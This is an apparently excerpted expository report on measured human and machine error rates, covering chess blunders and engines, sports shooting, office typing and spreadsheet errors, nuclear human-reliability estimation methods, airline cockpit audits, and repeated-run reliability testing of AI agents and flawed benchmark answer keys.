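Elite players therefore go from about one blunder in 900 moves to about one in 12 as positions become more dangerous. In the most dangerous of these positions, they blunder more often than amateurs do in the easy ones. Anderson and colleagues also found in the raw data that players rated 2700, among the best in the world, erred more often when 90% of the available moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when 30% were.

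They also tested how well a computer could predict blunders from the difficulty of the position, the players' ratings and the time left on the clock. Half of the amateur decisions in the test set were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions from difficulty alone were right 75% of the time, compared with 55% for ratings alone and 53% for time alone. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not improve the predictions.

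A chess player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200 because a modest advantage on each move adds up over a game, just as small error rates add up over a long task. On a single move, the difficulty of the position matters more than the player's skill because positions vary so much, from those with only one wrong move to those with only one right move. How much each factor matters therefore depends on the mix of positions and players in the data. When Anderson and colleagues compared decisions in exactly the same position, ratings alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy.

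In a few common positions, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones. The pattern remained among players who had at least ten seconds left and took longer than usual over the move, so time pressure doesn't explain it. Anderson and colleagues compare it to children who say "spoke" until they learn the rule for the past tense, then start saying "speaked". If the comparison is right, these are what Reason calls rule-based mistakes, in which a player applies a sound general rule to a position where it fails.

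The elite players' error rates are probably closer to those of full effort than any in the economists' experiments, because the players had skill, a good method and a strong reason to win. These rates still may not be the lowest the players could reach, because positions with so few pieces come late in the game, when players may be tired. The elite records also contain no information about time. The amateur rates come from very fast chess, so they are weak evidence of how well the same people could play with an hour to think.

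The measured error rate depends heavily on which moves are counted as opportunities for error. Slashdot's *When Chess Players Blunder* describes an analysis by Joe Doliner, who used a chess program to check almost 5 million moves from games played in 2014. The program found 67,175 blunders that worsened the player's position by the equivalent of two pawns or more, or about one in 74 moves. This rate relies on the program's evaluations and includes moves at every stage of the game, so it can't be compared with the tablebase rates.

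### Chess engines against the same standard

Chess programs, or *engines*, beat every human player, but they too make errors in endgames. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) tested two of the strongest engines on positions with three to five pieces in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*. In the first test, each engine chose a move from its neural network alone, without looking ahead. Stockfish gave up the win in 1.47% of winning positions and the draw in 1.67% of drawn positions. For Leela Chess Zero, the rates were 1.32% and 1.07%.

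As with people, the error rate depended heavily on the position. With a king and rook against a lone king, Stockfish made no errors in almost 25,000 positions. When it had a queen against a rook and the correct result was a draw, it made errors in 9.6% of positions. In four of the harder endgames, Sadmine and colleagues then let the engines examine up to 400 positions before moving, and both made far fewer errors.

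These rates aren't directly comparable with the elite human rate for positions of medium difficulty, although they look similar. Sadmine and colleagues generated positions by placing pieces on the board in every legal way or sampling from such arrangements, while the human players reached theirs through play. An engine without search is also far from full effort, and even 400 positions is a tiny search for a program that can examine millions in a second. The researchers limited both engines to a rating of 2850, about that of the best human players.

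A system with a low average error rate can still make errors that a person would rarely make, as Stockfish did in some chess endgames. With a king, queen and rook against a king and pawn, it failed to win in 0.26% of winning positions. In 87% of those failures, one of its pieces was already threatening the pawn. Human players usually take such a pawn and leave the opponent with a bare king.

An engine can avoid such errors altogether by looking up the answer in a tablebase. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post by revoof on the chess site Lichess, announced that free tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces. Since a system's full effort includes its tools, the best achievable error rate in these endgames is zero, apart from faults in the software or hardware. No comparable figure exists for the rest of the game. Researchers at the University of Alberta (2024)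 point out that openings and middlegames are too complicated for any person or computer to know what perfect play is.

### Free throws and short putts

Some tasks in sport change much less from one attempt to the next. A basketball free throw is always an unopposed shot from the same line at the same hoop. Players in the NBA, the main American professional league, take more than 50,000 free throws a season and miss between a fifth and a quarter of them. Stephen Curry, one of the best free-throw shooters in the league's history, is highly paid and has practised the shot since childhood. He has missed about one in 11 over his career, which is barely one nine (90%) of reliability.

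Error rates can look much lower over short runs. In the 2008–09 season José Calderón missed only three of 154 free throws, or 2%, which gives an upper bound of about 5% by the same reasoning as the rule of three. But he missed about 13% over his whole career. The bound is misleading because people remember that season for being the best of thousands, and a record chosen for its success is a poor estimate of what the player will do next.

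Players on the American professional golf tour miss about one putt in 25 from three feet and about half from eight feet, according to figures compiled by the researcher Mark Broadie. The error rate is about 12 times as high from the longer distance, even though the player, the club and the prize money are the same.

Professional players don't always perform at their best, even with large prizes at stake. Pope and Schweitzer analysed more than 2.5 million putts on the same tour in a 2011 study that Enke and colleagues cite as field evidence of bias. Players' success rate was about two percentage points lower when putting for one under par than when putting for par from a comparable position. Each stroke counts equally towards the final score, so the players had no good reason to putt better in one case. They most likely tried harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Ariely and colleagues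 cite an Australian study in which elite basketball players made a smaller share of their free throws in games than in training. The miss rate in competition is therefore above the error floor.

### What could set an error floor

Practiced, motivated people still make errors for at least three reasons. Their attention sometimes lapses, they don't repeat a movement exactly, and they become less accurate when they work faster. Researchers measure each of these separately.

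Psychologists measure lapses of attention by showing people signals so clear that anyone paying attention would identify them. Accuracy normally improves as a signal gets stronger, but it often levels off slightly below 100%. The remaining error is the *lapse rate*. When researchers fit curves to the answers of trained observers, they commonly allow for a lapse rate of up to about 5%. If an observer has a lapse rate of 1%, neither a stronger signal nor more knowledge will bring the error rate below one in 100, because neither helps when the observer isn't paying attention. Lapse rates vary between people and with tiredness, so a measured rate is a minimum error rate only for that person in that state.

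Movements vary even when a person or an animal has practised them for years. Churchland, Afshar and Shenoy recorded single neurons in monkeys that had practised a reach many times, and reported in 2006 that small differences in brain activity before a reach predicted small differences in the reach. They estimated that at least half of the variation arose while the brain was preparing the movement. Noise in the nerves and muscles during the movement can account for much of the rest. A player who decides on the same shot twice will therefore make two slightly different shots.

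A simple model shows how this noise becomes an error rate. It assumes that a golfer aims correctly and that the direction of the putt varies around the aim in a bell curve. From eight feet, the hole looks three-eighths as wide as from three feet. If the golfer misses 4% of putts from three feet, the model predicts a miss rate of 44% from eight feet. The real figure is about 50%, and slopes and the speed of the ball can account for the difference. Most of the extra misses at eight feet could therefore come from the same unsteadiness that causes the few misses at three feet.

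Under the same model, a free-throw shooter who misses 9% of shots would miss only about 0.07% if their scatter halved, a gain of two nines. This assumes that errors vary along a single dimension and follow a bell curve even at the extremes. Doubling the width of the target would have the same effect. Nobody has halved the scatter of the best shooters, but designers of tools and controls can often make the target bigger. The gain would be smaller if some misses come from lapses, because those aren't part of the bell curve.

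Speed makes aiming harder. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts had people tap back and forth between two targets as fast as they could while staying accurate. The time per movement followed what is now called *Fitts's law*:

time = a + b × log₂(2D / W)

Here D is the distance between the targets, W is their width, and a and b are constants for the person and the tool. Halving the width or doubling the distance adds b to the movement time, and b was roughly a tenth of a second in Fitts's experiment. Someone who doesn't take the extra time will miss more often.

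In the chess data, players also made worse decisions when they had less time. In the longer version of their study, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2017) found that amateurs with ten seconds left for the rest of the game blundered on about 5% to 7.5% of moves, depending on their skill. When time had almost run out, the rate was close to 11% at every skill level, because strong players had no time to use their advantage.

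The rates hardly fell any further once players had more than ten seconds left. This is probably not an error floor, because players with a minute left don't necessarily spend it on the next move. In nine common positions, the median decision took only 0.735 seconds. Comparing quick moves with slow ones can't reveal the floor either. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position, presumably because people stop to think when they don't know what to do. To measure the effect of extra time, an experimenter would have to assign it at random and make sure that players use it.

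## Error counts from offices, cockpits and nuclear control rooms

Researchers have counted errors at work by comparing finished work with a correct version or by watching people do their jobs. Few jobs have an answer key as exact as a chess tablebase, or a scorer who records every attempt. For emergencies that almost never happen, safety engineers estimate the error rate. Both counts and estimates depend heavily on whether people had a chance to correct their mistakes first.

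### Typing, calculation and program code

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has spent years compiling error rates for office work. His *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that people get about 0.2% to 0.5% of mechanical actions wrong, such as typing a word or pointing to a cell. The rate is 2% to 5% for work that takes more thought, such as writing a sentence, a line of code or a spreadsheet formula. The LessWrong post *studies of human error rate*, which is about Panko's website, quotes an error rate of about 1.5% for multiplying five-digit numbers.

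Typing error rates depend heavily on whether people correct their mistakes. In older studies, mostly of professional typists, researchers told people not to correct errors and found error rates of 1.0% to 3.2%. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) recorded 168,960 volunteers who each copied 15 sentences and could correct their mistakes. In the finished text, 1.17% of characters were wrong, but 6.3% of keypresses were backspace or delete. In a subsample of 783 people, wrong, missing and extra letters came to about 3.1%, including those the typists later fixed. If the subsample is typical, people corrected about three in five of their errors.

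The 1.17% typing error rate is at least twice Panko's rate for mechanical actions, even though it excludes corrected errors. The volunteers were trying to type quickly as well as accurately, and many had no training. The fastest tenth left 0.71% of characters wrong and the slowest tenth 1.78%, so the slow typists weren't gaining accuracy by taking their time.

The table adds the rates for programs and spreadsheets from Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*.

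| Opportunity for error | Error rate | Sample | Errors already removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystroke, older studies | 1.0% to 3.2% | Mostly professional typists | None |
| Character of finished text | 1.17% | 168,960 volunteers | Those the typist noticed |
| Line of program code | 1.9% to 3.7% | Four collections, about 10,000 inspections | Those the programmer fixed before inspection |
| Spreadsheet cell, laboratory | 3.9% | 967 people in 14 studies | Those the person fixed while working |
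| Spreadsheet cell, business use | 1.2% | 3,856 cells in one spreadsheet | Those people fixed before the final audit |

The figures for program code include only errors that inspectors found. Inspectors miss many errors, so the programmers must have left more than this.

### The price of a wall

Some of the laboratory rates might be high because the problems were hard or required accounting knowledge. Panko tested this in *Hitting the Wall* (1996) by giving 72 business students a simple problem. They had 45 minutes to build a spreadsheet that priced a wall in brick or lava rock, given its dimensions, the cost of materials, the wages and the profit margin. A correct model had 25 cells, which makes 1,800 cells for 72 models. The students made 30 errors, a rate of 1.7% per cell, and 27 of the 72 models (38%) contained at least one.

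The formula for long tasks comes close to predicting this. If each cell independently has a 1.7% chance of being wrong, about 35% of 25-cell models will contain an error. But the errors weren't all independent. Eleven of the 30 came from overlooking that each crew had two people, a detail that appeared in a sentence with several other numbers to remember. Clearer wording might have prevented these eleven errors and lowered the error rate to 1.1%, without any extra effort from the students.

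The students had already corrected whatever they noticed while working. No typing errors remained in the 864 cells that held numbers, which by the rule of three suggests a rate below about one in 290 cells. Panko then gave most of the students 20 minutes of instruction in finding errors and asked them to check their models, without saying whether anything was wrong. Only three of the 19 who had a faulty model fixed it.

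The students' work wasn't quite full effort, because they got full credit for trying their best and nothing depended on their answers. But only 9% said they had too little time, and the large bonuses in Nairobi did little to help people who didn't know they were wrong.

Panko argues that error rates are nearly the same across fields for tasks of similar difficulty, but difficulty varies a great deal even among spreadsheet formulas. In other experiments that Panko reviewed, 21 experienced users from industry got 11.3% of their formulas wrong, and students got 6.6% to 16.8% wrong when linking one worksheet to another. Task difficulty can outweigh skill, as in chess endgames. The experienced users wrote more complex formulas than the students who did the wall task, and had a higher error rate as a result.

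With an error rate of 1% per cell, a chain of ten cells has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and a chain of twenty has about an 18% chance. Panko's 1996 paper overstates this risk when it states that such chains will almost certainly contain an error. But business spreadsheets are often much larger. Researchers found 65,806 spreadsheets on the servers of two organisations, with an average of over 4,000 formulas each, though many of the formulas were copies of others. When auditors and other inspectors spent days on each of 85 working spreadsheets, they found errors in 94% of them.

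### Estimating errors that nobody can count

A nuclear plant may never have the emergency that its operators train for, so nobody can count how often real crews fail in it. Safety engineers instead use a *human error probability*, the estimated chance that a person or crew will fail at a defined task. The best-known method for estimating it is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*.

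An analyst using THERP breaks a job into small steps, such as reading a meter or closing a valve, and looks up an error probability for each. The analyst adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress, then draws a tree in which every step branches into success and failure. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the chance of that outcome. The analyst also estimates the chance that someone will notice each error in time. Swain and Guttmann drew their probabilities from plant and military records, simulators, laboratory experiments and expert opinion. They thought these good enough to compare designs within a plant and to make "gross comparisons among plants".

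According to Panko, a later edition of the handbook doubles the error probability when a skilled person works step by step under moderately high stress, and multiplies it by five if the task requires diagnosis and decisions. For people with less than six months' experience, the multipliers are four and ten. Very low stress also doubles the error rate, presumably because bored people pay less attention. Panko concludes that experience stops reducing errors after about six months. The multipliers are partly based on judgement, so they are weak evidence for this limit, but several other studies also found that beginners make only about twice as many errors as experienced people.

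HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker to use. The British ergonomist Jeremy Williams developed it in the 1980s. The analyst treats the task as a whole and picks the closest of eight general types, each with a nominal error probability.

| Type of task | Nominal error probability |
|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no idea of the likely consequences | 0.55 |
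| Changing a system's state in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 |
| Complex, requiring a high level of comprehension and skill | 0.16 |
| Fairly routine, done rapidly or with little attention | 0.09 |
| Routine, highly practised and rapid, requiring little skill | 0.02 |
| Changing a system's state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 |
| Completely familiar, well designed and highly practised, done several times an hour | 0.0004 |
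| Responding to a system's command with the help of an automated supervisory system | 0.00002 |

Suppose a technician has to return a pump to service after maintenance, following a written procedure with some checking. The nominal probability is 0.003. The technician is short of time, which in HEART can multiply the error probability by up to 11. The procedure is also vague about what counts as a finished job, which can multiply it by up to 5. The analyst decides how much of each effect applies, say 40% of the first and 20% of the second. Each multiplier is then

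1 + share × (maximum − 1)

which gives 5 for the shortage of time and 1.8 for the vague procedure. The result is

0.003 × 5 × 1.8 = 0.027

or about one failure in 37 attempts. The calculation shows which improvement would help most, since giving the technician enough time would cut the estimate to about one in 185. But the shares are the analyst's opinion. Someone who thought both conditions applied in full would get 0.165, and someone who dismissed both would get 0.003, a 55-fold difference for the same pump.

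HEART's value of 0.0004, or one error in 2,500, is the closest to an error rate at full effort. Williams defines it for a highly motivated and experienced person who understands what failure would mean and has time to correct an error. The value is five to twelve times lower than Panko's rate for mechanical actions, possibly in part because the person has time to make corrections. The last value in the table is 20 times lower still, but it describes a person working with a machine that interprets the situation for them.

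### Comparing the estimates with observed errors

In the 1990s Barry Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 British assessors to estimate error probabilities for 30 tasks whose real error rates were on record. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used a third method. About 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the recorded rate. This is accurate enough to distinguish a dangerous task from a safe one, but a factor of ten is also the difference between 99% and 99.9% reliability.

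Simulators let researchers count errors in emergencies directly. In simulator records for the APR1400, a South Korean reactor, operators made errors in 0.31% of checks that combined several pieces of information and in 3.13% of control actions that needed continuous adjustment. SPAR-H, a simplified method used by NRC analysts, starts from an error probability of 0.1% for an action. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains that this figure is for simple actions such as pressing a button or turning a dial, and that analysts raise it for stress and complexity. The 0.1% and 3.13% figures may therefore both be right, but an analyst who used the starting value for every control action could underestimate some error rates by a factor of about 30.

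Simulator crews know that an emergency is coming, and nobody will be hurt if they fail. Plant records come from real work, but they list errors that caused a reportable event and seldom show how often staff did the same task correctly. This makes them more useful for learning how errors combine than for estimating error rates. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) cites a review of 35 events at nuclear plants, most of which involved six to twelve small failures that would have mattered little individually.

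Engineers have developed about fifty methods for estimating human error, many without a strong basis in data, and the resulting uncertainty has sometimes been large enough to affect regulatory decisions. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, therefore brings together error rates from nuclear plants, simulators, other industries and laboratory experiments in 27 tables. Twenty tables cover the effects of particular conditions, such as noise, fatigue and interruptions, and one covers the lowest error rates people reach in the best conditions. The collection also includes expert judgement, so it isn't a purely observational check on the older methods.

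The NRC used these data to build a new method, IDHEAS-ECA. Its lowest error probabilities are about one in 10,000 for noticing a signal or carrying out an action, and one in 1,000 for understanding a situation or deciding what to do. The tenfold difference fits Panko's finding that people make more errors when a task takes more thought.

### The lowest error rates that analysts may claim

Multiplying human error probabilities can produce unrealistically small numbers. If three errors are independent and each has a probability of one in 1,000, all three would happen together only once in a billion emergencies. But human errors, like equipment failures, can share a cause, such as a crew misunderstanding what is wrong with the plant. THERP therefore raises the probability of a second error after a first to about 5%, 15% or 50%, depending on how closely the actions are linked.

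Analysts can still judge the errors to be independent and calculate a tiny probability. In 2005 the NRC's guidance on good practice suggested a lower limit of about one in 100,000 for the probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence occurring together, because analysts can hardly rule out random events that their methods omit, such as a heart attack. Many analysts treated this figure as a hard limit. Whaley and colleagues consulted the people who wrote the guidance and found that they hadn't meant it that way and had mainly wanted analysts to think about dependence between errors.

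Whaley and colleagues suggest the same limit for a single human error. They put the rate of death from heart attacks among men aged 40 to 50 at about one in a million per hour, citing the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. An error probability of one in a million is then hardly believable, because the operator is as likely to die of a heart attack within the hour. The principle is sound, but the heart attack rate must be too high. It would mean that almost 0.9% of these men die of heart attacks each year, about twice the share of American men of that age who now die of all causes. A control room also has several operators, so one heart attack would not necessarily stop the crew from doing its job.

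The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the electricity industry, reviewed the lower limits that different methods set on the probability of human failure in *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010). A French method, MERMOS, adds between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 to its estimate for failures that nobody has imagined. In other methods, the limit depends on the conditions or follows from the multipliers used. EPRI concluded that all the limits reflect their authors' judgement and that "none is grounded on objective evidence".

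Practice at American plants varied just as widely. EPRI received seven responses from six utilities. One had a written lower limit of one in 10,000 on the estimated probability of a single error but in practice used one in 1,000, while others had no limit. For several errors in one sequence, the limits ranged from one in 100,000 to one in two million, and one utility had none but reviewed anything below one in 100 million. One utility gave counts for four plants, where only three of 253 estimates for single errors had to be raised to meet the limit.

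EPRI worried that a limit can make a plant look more dangerous than it is. In some accidents at boiling-water reactors, operators have tens of hours to start cooling a large pool of water and can do it in several ways. A typical estimate of the chance that they fail to act is one in 100,000. EPRI thought such a failure almost inconceivable, but because the equipment is so reliable, even this small chance adds noticeably to the calculated risk of core damage. The limit also turned some findings of very low risk into more serious ones when inspectors assessed problems at plants that were shut down.

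Whaley and colleagues are less confident that plenty of time makes people reliable. At Three Mile Island, the American plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979, operators had hours to respond and still made errors. They would instead ask how likely people are to make an error that stops them from getting it right later. This is a good objection to relying on time alone, but EPRI's example also assumes training, many indications of the problem and repeated checks on whether the response has worked.

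A limit can also lead an analyst to count the same danger more than once. Presley and colleagues describe two accident sequences that begin with the same event and share two human errors but differ in the third. If an analyst raises the probability of each combination of errors to one in 100,000, the total is two in 100,000. But if the limit represents a heart attack that would cause both combinations, the true total is one in 100,000. A large plant model can contain thousands of such sequences. Raising them all to the same value also hides the difference between an accident with two chances of recovery and one with five, and doesn't show the plant's staff what to improve.

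Presley and colleagues also give reasons for keeping some limit. Software that calculates plant risk discards very unlikely sequences, so an analyst who wrongly assumes independence may cause it to discard an important one. Existing methods also leave out influences such as a poor safety culture. Using a limit as a prompt to recheck the analysis avoids most of the problems of double counting, because the analyst doesn't have to put the number into the final calculation.

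EPRI proposed three error rates for a simple task: one in 10,000 when operators are short of time or might be distracted, one in 100,000 in good conditions, and one in a million in the best conditions. It set the first somewhat below the failure rate of typical equipment and the second between the other two. These values help engineers by keeping imagined human errors from dominating the results, but they aren't evidence of how often people make mistakes.

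Researchers later tried to derive a limit from observation. They watched nuclear crews in 107 simulated emergencies, which lasted 2,362 minutes in total, and looked for a kind of error that the usual methods leave out. In this error, an operator who is following a procedure also operates equipment that the procedure doesn't mention, and makes the plant less safe. It happened twice. From a statistical model, the researchers estimated a basic rate of 0.00044 per minute. They then multiplied it by the chance that nobody would put the error right, using 0.5 for the operator and colleagues, 0.05 for an adviser who checks the plant every 15 minutes, and 0.034 for the next shift. For a task with 30 minutes of important work and more than eight hours to spare, this gives

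0.00044 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.034 × 30 ≈ 0.000011

or about one in 90,000. The result is very close to the traditional limit, but it offers only weak support. Two errors in 2,362 minutes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 10,000 minutes to one in 330. The 0.05 comes from THERP's rules for dependence, which have no clear empirical basis. For an inexperienced crew facing conflicting goals, the same calculation gives about one in 3,400.

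Most of the reliability in this estimate comes from correcting the error after it is made. With less than five minutes to spare, the operators are just as likely to make the error, but nobody has time to correct it, so the estimated failure probability rises more than a thousandfold, to 1.3%.

### Errors on ordinary flights

Airlines can observe how crews recover from errors on normal flights. In a *line operations safety audit* (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the cockpit and records each error, the crew's response and the outcome. The airline agrees not to punish anyone for what the observer sees. Robert Helmreich's research group at the University of Texas developed the method with airlines in the 1990s.

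In early audits of about 300 flights at three airlines, crews made at least one error on roughly two thirds of flights and averaged about two errors per flight. Around 85% of the errors had no consequences. The rest led to another error or put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong altitude or speed. Some types of error had consequences much more often than others.

| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share of these with consequences |
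|---|---|---|
| Deliberate departure from procedure | 54% | 2% |
| Error in carrying out a procedure | 29% | 23% |
| Poor communication | 6% | 11% |
| Lack of skill or knowledge | 5% | 69% |
| Poor decision | 6% | 43% |

More than half of these errors were deliberate acts, such as running through a checklist from memory. James Reason would call them violations, and without them the average falls to about one error per flight. Errors from a lack of skill or knowledge were only 5% of the total but caused about a quarter of the consequences. Trying harder during the flight would do little to prevent these errors.

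Later audits covered more than 4,500 flights at airlines around the world between 2002 and 2006. Crews made errors on about 80% of flights and averaged about three errors per flight. About a quarter of the errors led to another error or an undesired aircraft state, and about a third of flights entered such a state. Crews nearly always brought the aircraft back under proper control. Large airliners had fewer than one fatal accident per million flights at the time, so crews made at least three million errors for every fatal accident.

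Crews failed to notice or respond to about 45% of errors, but only about 25% of errors had consequences. Many uncorrected errors were therefore harmless, because the flight had enough margin to absorb them. For example, a crew that sets the wrong radio frequency may have several minutes before anyone needs to use it. Airliner safety depends on this margin as well as on the crew's ability to recover from errors.

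Crews knew someone was watching, which should have brought them closer to their maximum performance, so it is hard to blame carelessness for errors on four flights in five. The true number was probably higher, since an observer can't see a pilot misread an instrument and silently correct the error.

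## Repeated tests of AI systems on the same tasks

An AI system usually starts each run with no memory of the last one, so testers can give it the same task many times and see whether the result changes. An airline crew can't repeat a flight this way because they would remember the first attempt. Most published AI scores still come from a single run per task, so they don't show whether the result would change on another run.

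Suppose one AI system always fails the same ten tasks out of 100, and another has a one-in-ten chance of failing any task it attempts. Running each task once gives both systems a score of about 90%. A company that uses the first system can find the ten tasks and give them to people. The second system can fail a task it completed yesterday, but a second attempt will usually work.

### Counting runs that all succeed

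*τ-bench* (2024), a test in which AI agents serve simulated customers of shops and airlines, introduced a measure that separates the two. *Pass^k* is the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. As with the steps of a long task, a success rate of p gives p^k. For five runs, the results are

fixed failures: 0.9 × 1^5 + 0.1 × 0^5 = 0.90

scattered failures: 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

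An older measure with a similar name, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. For five runs it is still 90% with fixed failures but 99.999% with scattered ones. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where automatic tests can identify a successful attempt, while pass^k suits customer service, where the first answer goes straight to the customer.

These two systems are the extremes. Any system that succeeds on 90% of runs has a pass^5 between 59% and 90%, and the more scattered its failures are, the lower its pass^5 is. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the older model GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks in τ-bench on a single run and 25% on all eight runs. The second figure would have been 2% if every task had been equally likely to fail on each run, and 61% if the same tasks had failed every time. GPT-4o could therefore do some tasks dependably and many others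 only sometimes.

Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. The unbiased estimate for a task is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If four out of five runs succeed, six of the ten pairs consist of two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, and this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

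This choice noticeably changes the result in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which reports tests of several models on 507 business tasks with 20 runs each. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46% of runs. It completed 44 tasks (8.7%) every time, failed 77 every time and had mixed results on the other 386. The paper gives a pass^20 of 11.75% because it estimates the figure from each task's success rate, so a task that succeeded 19 times out of 20 counts as 0.36 of a success.

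By the same generous estimate, Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%, and GPT-6 Astra came second with 46.9%. Astra was fifth on single runs, with 58%, so at least three models that beat it on single runs had a lower pass^20. Most of Astra's successes came from tasks that it completed nearly every time. Kimi-K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once but had a pass^20 of only 17.6%.

Repetition can also show that a system fails some tasks consistently. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical work in several stages, GLM-5.3-Flash attempted each task three times. In one group of 48 tasks, it got 54% right at least once and 31% right every time. In another group of 18 tasks, it failed every attempt, and three more attempts at each would probably have failed too.

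Developers also need repeated runs to judge changes to a system. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends comparing which tasks succeed on every run before and after a change. If an update makes 12 tasks dependable and 3 others undependable, McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only those 15 tasks. Fifteen flips of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 3.5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real, but users who relied on the three tasks that became undependable will still be worse off.

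### Accuracy and reliability since 2024

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether newer models are also more reliable. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks were 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, changed the format of the data, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the models how confident they were in their results.

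They measured consistency by the formula

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the others, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The system with fixed failures would score 1. The system with scattered failures would score 0.64 over very many runs, but about 0.71 on average over five, because a handful of runs often happen to agree. Rabanser and colleagues corrected this calculation after readers found a mistake in an earlier version.

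The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness (how well accuracy holds up when conditions change) and the quality of the agents' confidence ratings. Accuracy rose rapidly over the two years, while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general-assistant tasks.

*Calibration*, the part of the score that measures how well stated confidence matches actual success, improved noticeably. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it says it is 80% sure. Agents did not consistently improve on another part, *discrimination*, which measures whether they give higher confidence to their successes than to their failures. An agent that always says "70%" and succeeds 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so a user can't use its ratings to decide which results to check.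 On GAIA, discrimination got worse in some of the newest models.

Most models still performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Newer models broke fewer rules in customer service, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely.

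Consistency barely improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Another possible explanation is that the formula gives a perfect score to a model that fails every task. If a better model completes a task three times in five that earlier models always failed, accuracy rises but consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. This effect may account for some of the apparent stagnation. Pass^k avoids the problem because it gives no credit for consistent failure.

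The researchers acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and that they ran each benchmark with only one *scaffold*, the program that connects a model to its tools. Another language model judged the safety violations, and other people might reasonably combine the measures differently. Where possible, the researchers set the models' *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, to zero, but small differences in how servers round and group calculations still made runs vary. Some agents may be most accurate at a higher temperature, so these tests could overstate how consistent agents are at full effort.

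Rabanser and colleagues also respond to the objection that a separate measure of reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They say this is true only of a model with perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it. The possible values of pass^k support their reply for now, since an agent that succeeds on 60% of runs could have a pass^5 anywhere from 8% to 60%. At 99.9% accuracy the range narrows to between 99.5% and 99.9%, so the objection becomes stronger as accuracy rises. But even at 99.9%, one system could fail at least once in five runs on five times as many tasks as another with the same accuracy.

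### Wrong answer keys

Running a test repeatedly doesn't reveal errors in the test itself. If the answer key is wrong, a system that gives the right answer every time appears to fail every time. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the agents' accuracy and especially their calibration, because agents that were confident in correct answers no longer looked overconfident.

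In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues checked 15 popular tests that many developers considered solved. Models typically scored 90% to 95% on such tests, and people tended to blame the remaining errors on the answer keys. The researchers gave the questions to several models and inspected every question that at least one model answered differently from the key. They corrected wrong answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One removed problem described ten cattle stalls and later referred to twenty. They called the revised tests *platinum* benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

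Of the 3,062 questions taken from the 14 text-only tests, 336 (11%) had a flaw. This is a minimum, because the method misses any question where the answer key is wrong and all the models' answers match it. On eight of these tests, flawed questions caused most of the apparent model errors. The table shows three tests that differed widely.

| Test | Questions checked | Average errors per model before cleaning | Average errors after cleaning | Share of errors caused by the test |
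|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic stories (SVAMP) | 300 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 300 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| What a pronoun refers to (Winograd) | 200 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

The common excuse was therefore right about only some tests. On the pronoun questions, nearly all the errors were real. In one question, someone stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Several leading models answered that "it" referred to the pen, but the correct answer was the coffee.

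The best model was OpenAI's o1 with its reasoning effort set to high, which made 13 errors on the 2,752 cleaned text questions, or about one in 212. It made none on the 273 cleaned arithmetic stories, but by the rule of three, that shows only that its error rate on such stories was below about one in 91. *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) describes a cleaned version of the full GSM8K test that keeps 1,209 of its 1,319 problems. A perfect score on that version would lower the bound only to about one in 400.

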